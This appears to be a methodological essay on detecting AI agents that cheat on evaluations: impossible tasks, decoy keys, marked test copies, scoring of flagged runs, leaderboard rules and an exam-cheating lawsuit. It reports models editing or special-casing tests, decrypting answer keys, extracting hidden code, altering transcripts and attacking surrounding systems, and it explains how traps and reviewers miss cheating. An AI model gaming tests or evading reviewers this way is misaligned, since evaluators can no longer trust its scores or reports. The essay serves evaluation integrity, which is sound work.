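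A low rate here doesn't show that a model will leave answer keys alone. Gray Swan's scenarios are ordinary tasks, and a model that respects boundaries when cleaning up storage may still look up a walkthrough during a security test. The instructions also matter. In Vaid's experiments, when agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any others cheat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures in its own tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

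### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Transcript review depends on someone's judgement of what the agent did. A tester can avoid most of that judgement by making a task impossible, so that almost any pass reveals cheating. *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark from 2025, does this by altering the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradict the instructions. In one task, the correct result for a certain input is 2 but the altered test requires 3, so a program that follows the instructions must fail.

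The researchers used a language model to alter the tests. For the tasks based on SWE-bench, they ran the original fix and an empty fix through the altered tests and removed any task where either fix passed. Agents could read and edit the tests, had up to ten tries, and saw which tests had failed. The researchers told them to follow the specification and leave the tests alone.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, but only 2.9% of the simpler tasks based on LiveCodeBench. Some models edited the tests despite the instruction, while others wrote code that recognised the test inputs and returned the wrong answers the tests required. These rates are for models from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

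The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often GPT-5 cheated on LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests. It cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under one that told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed. On the more complex SWE-bench tasks, the stricter prompt lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still write code to fit them. A few agents passed impossible tasks without seeing the tests, mostly because they had written general code that happened to allow for unexpected requirements. So passing an impossible task is very strong evidence of cheating only if the agent could see the tests.

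Impossible tasks also give testers transcripts in which they know the agent cheated, so they can measure how much cheating a reviewer model catches. In *ImpossibleBench*, reviewer models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. If a reviewer that catches cheating at the SWE-bench rates flags 10% of runs and raises no false alarms, the true cheating rate is between 15% and 24%.

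A trap can also be a solvable task with a tempting shortcut. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave agents tasks in which they could skip a verification step or infer the answer from nearby data. The 13 models tested took such shortcuts at rates from 0% to 13.9%. An agent always has an honest way to finish these tasks, but someone has to decide what counts as a shortcut.

### Decoy answers

Putting deliberately wrong answers in a key can also reveal that someone has seen it. Some human examinations include "Trojan horse" items, which are easy questions that don't count towards the score and have a wrong answer in the stored key. Able candidates usually answer these correctly, so a candidate who does well on hard questions but gives exactly the stored wrong answers to the easy ones has probably memorised a stolen key.

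A tester can put a false copy of the answer key where an agent would look only if it were searching for answers, and keep the real key on the scorer's machine. If the agent submits an answer that matches the false copy, that is strong evidence that it used the copy. The evidence is stronger the less likely an honest agent is to give the same answer.

Suppose agents cheat in 1% of a million runs and submit the decoy in a fifth of those. The decoy is a random number that an honest agent would submit once in 10,000 runs.

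| | Runs | Submitted the decoy | Didn't submit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Honest | 990,000 | 99 | 989,901 |

About 95% of the 2,099 runs that submitted the decoy involved cheating. But not submitting it is almost no evidence of honesty. It lowers the probability of cheating only from 1% to 0.8%, because most of the agents that cheated used another source.

The decoy must not be a mistake that honest agents are likely to make. If 1% of them made it, 9,900 honest runs would submit the decoy, and only 17% of the runs submitting it would involve cheating. This risk is greater with language models because they often give the same wrong answers. Multiple-choice questions are also unsuitable, because an honest agent could easily pick the decoy.

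A tester can run agents without access to the false key to measure how often they give the decoy answer anyway. If none do so in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, only 40% of the runs that submitted the decoy would involve cheating. A long random string is a safer decoy because the tester can calculate the chance of guessing it. Security tasks can use such strings as false flags.

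The BrowseComp case shows how a decoy can catch one agent and miss another. Claude Opus 4.6 submitted one decrypted answer directly, so it would probably have submitted a decoy too. The other time, it first checked the answer with a web search, which might have exposed a decoy as false. Because an agent can read an answer without submitting it, a tester should also record whether the agent opened the decoy.

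### Marked copies

If several organisations hold a private test, the owner can give each a slightly different copy. The simplest method is to put a different random marker in each copy. If a marker later turns up in a model's output or on a website, the owner knows which copy leaked.

Someone who reposts the questions may delete an obvious marker, so the owner can also vary the content. Ten decoy items, each with two possible false answers, give 2^10, or 1,024, different combinations. A thief who doesn't know which items are decoys will probably copy the combination with the rest of the file. The owner needs more decoys if only part of the file is likely to leak.

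Two recipients who compare their copies can find and remove the differences. A marker also shows which copy leaked but not who leaked it. If an agent broke into one organisation's server, that organisation's marker would appear in the leak even though its staff had done nothing wrong.

### How traps and reviews fail

A transcript can be incomplete, or the agent may have altered it, as some did in July 2026.

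A model that recognises a trap may avoid it and still cheat elsewhere. Traps are easier to recognise if every false key has the same file name or every impossible task has the same kind of contradiction. They also become less useful once developers train on similar ones, because a model may learn to avoid such traps without becoming more honest in general. Testers can keep the traps' details private and change them regularly, but they can't treat a clean result as proof of honesty.

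False answers can also spread. If a tester plants decoys on a public site, other people may copy them into study material, and honest users may believe them. Crawlers may also add them to training data. A later model could then give a decoy answer from memory, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the model had looked it up during the run. Putting the false key inside a private test environment avoids most of this, as long as the tester keeps the transcripts private.

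Impossible tasks carry the most serious risk, because a persistent agent that can't find a solution may attack the systems around the test. Accidentally impossible tasks preceded both the attempt to get into AISI's systems and the July attack on Hugging Face. Testers should use deliberately impossible tasks only in a fully isolated environment and with a strict time limit. They can also give the agent an honest alternative, such as permission to stop and report that the task is impossible. That instruction was part of the prompt under which GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 1%, but a rate measured with the instruction is weak evidence of what the agent would do without it.

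## What to do with a score when a leak is suspected

Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks, and a reviewer finds that it looked up the answers to 10 of them. The tester then has to decide what score to publish, if any.

| What the tester does about the 10 flagged passes | Published score | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures | 60% | Too low if the agent could have solved some of them honestly |
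| Reruns them with the leak closed | 60% to 70% | Too high if the agent had already failed honestly before it cheated |
| Drops those tasks for every model | 67% (60 of 90) | Too high if the dropped tasks were harder than the rest, too low if they were easier |
| Voids the whole result | None | Loses the evidence from the other 90 tasks |
| Publishes a range | 60% to 70% | The true figure may be below 60% if the reviewer missed some cheating |

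The error depends largely on when the agent cheats. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks honestly. If it looks up an answer only after an honest attempt has failed, it passes all 100, and the reviewer flags about 50. Counting those as failures gives the right score, 50%. Rerunning them raises the score to 75%, with about 25 more passes, because the agent gets a second honest try at tasks it had failed.

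Now suppose the same agent looks up 50 answers before attempting those tasks. It solves about 25 of the others, so counting the flagged passes as failures gives only 25%, while rerunning the flagged tasks gives the right score. A transcript often shows whether the agent had already given up on a task before looking up the answer. If it doesn't, the tester can rerun every task instead of just the flagged ones, which takes more compute but gives each task the same number of tries.

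A tester who drops tasks has to drop them for every model. Otherwise the score of the model that cheated leaves out some of the tasks that were hardest for it, while the other models are still scored on them. Buchanan and colleagues found when they repaired Terminal-Bench that changing many tasks for every model doesn't necessarily change the ranking. Removing leaked tasks could change it more, because only some models will have used the leak.

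Counting cheated passes as failures also gives developers a reason to train models not to look up answers. If the tester only reruns the tasks, looking up answers carries no penalty.

### How Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp score

Claude Opus 4.6, working as a team of agents, originally scored 86.81% on BrowseComp (1,099 of 1,266 questions). An improved detection system then flagged 11 of its solutions, including the two for which it had decrypted the answer key. Those 11 questions are 0.87% of the test, so rejecting the flagged solutions could lower the score by at most 0.87 points.

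Anthropic added the leaking pages to its blocklist and reran the 11 questions. The model got eight right again and lost the other three, which lowered its score to 86.57%. Counting all 11 as failures would have given 85.94%, and dropping them would have given 86.69%.

The choice hardly matters here, because even the largest possible correction is smaller than the score's standard error, which is about one point from chance alone with 1,266 questions. The rerun score may still be slightly too high, since in at least one of the decryption cases the model had made hundreds of failed searches before it tried to find the key.

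Anthropic corrected its single-agent score differently. It marked three flagged solutions as incorrect without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The published 2.84-point advantage of using several agents is therefore based on scores corrected in two different ways. If Anthropic had counted every flagged solution as a failure in both setups, the advantage would have been 2.21 points, about a fifth smaller. Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup, so its published results for smaller token limits may still include leaks.

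### When the treatment decides the result

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the choice made a very large difference. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

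| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

GPT-5.6 scored 11.3 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the same runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The model could therefore look unremarkable or far ahead of its rivals.

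A time horizon is so sensitive because it is the task length at which a curve of success rates falls to 50%, and a few long tasks determine where that point lies. Suppose a model passes 75% of one-hour tasks. Of ten 16-hour tasks, it passes four honestly and two by cheating. The tester fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the pass rates at the two lengths, counting each doubling of length as one step.

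The model's estimated horizon changes more than tenfold depending on how the tester scores the two cheated passes. If they count as failures, the model passes 40% of the long tasks and the curve reaches 50% at 7.6 hours, which is the horizon. If the tester leaves them out, the model passes four of the remaining eight and the horizon is 16 hours. If they count as successes, it passes 60% and the horizon is 81 hours, about five times the length of the longest task.

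Leaving out the cheating attempts made METR's estimate especially uncertain because it left no data for several informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. Relying on other evidence is reasonable when one test fails, although the other scores came from the model's developer.

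The safest treatment depends on what the score is for. On a leaderboard, counting cheated passes as failures is cautious because the main danger is giving a model credit it hasn't earned. In a test for dangerous abilities, the same choice is less cautious, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. A tester who needs to rule out an ability should pay more attention to the upper end of the range of possible scores, and rerun the long tasks with the shortcuts closed.

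A fall in the number of flagged runs doesn't always mean that agents are behaving better. METR warns that if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, they may have learned to evade detection.

### Terminal-Bench's rules

METR ran its own test, but many leaderboards rely on results that developers submit. In 2026 the Terminal-Bench team tightened its rules for version 2.0 after finding several invalid submissions. Developers must now provide a transcript of every passing run for an AI judge to review. The team said it would publish the judge so developers could check their runs before submitting.

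Under the rules, if a model exploits a loophole, for example by finding a solution online, that run scores zero and the rest of the submission stands. If a developer alters the benchmark to help its agent or gives the agent information about specific tasks, the team takes down the whole submission, then decides case by case whether the developer may resubmit. Developers can challenge the judge's findings.

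The team listed the cases that had led to the rules:

- OpenBlock had changed the time limits in a submission to an earlier version of the benchmark. It said it hadn't known that this was forbidden. The team restored its entry once it had resubmitted with the correct limits, as Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) records.
- OpenBlock later stored encrypted solutions inside its agent's program. The team removed the entry, and the company apologised publicly.
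- QuantFlow had uploaded each task's tests along with its agent. It called this an accident. The team removed the entry and invited the company to resubmit.
- ForgeCode's agent begins by writing itself an instruction file, and in several runs it downloaded a solution and put it in the file. The team changed the scores of those runs to zero.

ForgeCode's case is hard to classify. The agent fetched the solutions itself, which looks like a model exploiting a loophole, but the company had designed the step that passed them on. Scoring only the affected runs as zero makes sense if the company didn't intend the step to collect answers, but would be too lenient if the company knew it was doing so.

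The leaderboard for version 2.1, which the team released in May 2026, carries a note that a Terminal-Bench team member ran the evaluation and verified the results. When the organiser runs the test, a developer has fewer chances to change time limits or upload test files by mistake. But the organiser then has to pay for the runs, which the leaderboard lists at more than $500 for some entries.

### The Nepal medical exam case

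Examination bodies usually have no transcript to consult, so they sometimes have to act on statistics. Doctors take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) to practise in the US. On January 31, 2024, its organisers announced that they had found a pattern of anomalous results associated with Nepal. They explained that highly irregular patterns can indicate earlier access to secure exam content. The organisers invalidated the scores of the examinees concerned and required them to take one or more validation exams.

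The decision affected 832 medical graduates, according to MDedge's *Judge Won't Overturn Invalidated USMLE Scores*. One of them, Latika Giri, had taken all three parts of the exam and was about to apply for hospital training in the US. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) told her that her answers showed "extremely improbable answer similarity" with those of others who took the same version at similar times, and also cited unusually high performance. Giri denied cheating and sued.

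Giri argued that the NBME had broken with its usual procedure, which lets suspected examinees respond and appeal while their scores stay valid. According to MDedge, the NBME replied that the rules allowed other procedures when the facts called for them. While the court considered the request, it suspended the deadline for examinees to respond, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘Discrimination’: Nepal doctors outraged after US licensing exam invalidates their scores*.

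On February 23, Judge Christopher Cooper of the federal district court in Washington refused to temporarily restore the scores. He put public safety first because the case concerned doctors' credentials. Nepyork's *Nepali Doctors Confront 3 Tough Choices* (2024) reports that Cooper cited "credible reports of cheating", rejected the discrimination claim and found that Giri had not shown a strong likelihood of winning. The preliminary ruling did not settle whether Giri had cheated.

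### Doubting a score and accusing a person

The USMLE statement questioned whether the scores were valid but didn't accuse any named person of misconduct. To doubt a score, an exam body needs reason to think the score may not reflect the candidate's ability. To accuse the candidate, it also has to show what they did and usually that they knew it was wrong. An honest candidate might have used a practice book without knowing it contained stolen questions, and their score would still be unreliable.

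The consequences of a mistake also differ. An exam body that wants to minimise expected harm should order a retest when the probability of an invalid score exceeds

threshold = harm of a needless retest / (harm of a needless retest + harm of accepting an invalid score)

If accepting an invalid score does four times as much harm as a needless retest, a retest is justified when the chance that the score is invalid exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If a false accusation does 19 times as much harm as letting a cheat go unaccused, an accusation is justified only when the chance of cheating exceeds 19/(19 + 1), or 95%. A flag with a 31% chance of being right, as in the earlier detector example, would justify a retest but not an accusation.

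Doubting a score can have serious consequences, as Giri's case shows. A graduate who loses valid scores just before applying for training may lose a year even if they pass the retest. Rerunning an agent takes only money and staff time, so AI testers can act on weaker evidence than exam bodies can.

Accusing a developer of cheating is more serious than removing its score. The test files in QuantFlow's upload were enough to invalidate its score, whatever the company intended. But under Terminal-Bench's rules, any such advantage counts as "cheating", and most readers will take that word to mean it was deliberate. It would be fairer to remove the score at once and describe what was in the files, then use the word only after the developer has had a chance to reply.

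### What a report should state

CAISI has called on evaluators to develop shared, standardised practices for finding and preventing cheating. Until they agree on some, readers depend on what each report discloses. A report on an agent's score should cover at least the following:

- The tools and network access. The report should say whether the agent could reach the whole web, a list of sites or nothing, and include any blocklist. Anthropic's system card names the tools used on Humanity's Last Exam and prints the blocklist in full.
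- The isolation. Readers need to know where the answer key and scorer were, whether simultaneous runs shared any services, and how the tester checked that the barriers worked.
- The transcript review. The report should give the number of transcripts reviewed, who or what reviewed them, and how much known cheating the reviewer missed. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review every transcript, and people then checked each one it flagged.
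- The flagged runs. The report should give their number for each model, what the agents did, how the tester scored them, and what the score would be under another treatment. It also needs the total number of runs. CAISI ran its Cybench tasks a different number of times for different models, so the three lookups by GPT-5 and one by o3 don't show which model cheated more often.
- Outside influence. METR discloses that OpenAI had to approve its post and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

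Without these details, a high score is hard to interpret. Kouremetis points out that the same Anthropic system card reported pass rates near 100% on Cybench without an audit for cheating. The model may have earned all of those passes without cheating, but a reader can't tell. In Kouremetis's own tests on security tasks, cheating made some models' pass rates up to five times too high.

Testers should also choose how to score flagged runs before they see the results, so that they can't pick the treatment that suits them. METR had a usual method, so it was clear that 11.3 hours was the figure it would normally have published. A tester who later finds more leaks should publish the correction beside the original score. Anthropic's system card has a changelog with the date, the old and new scores and the reason for each change, so anyone who quoted 86.81% can see why it is now 86.57%.
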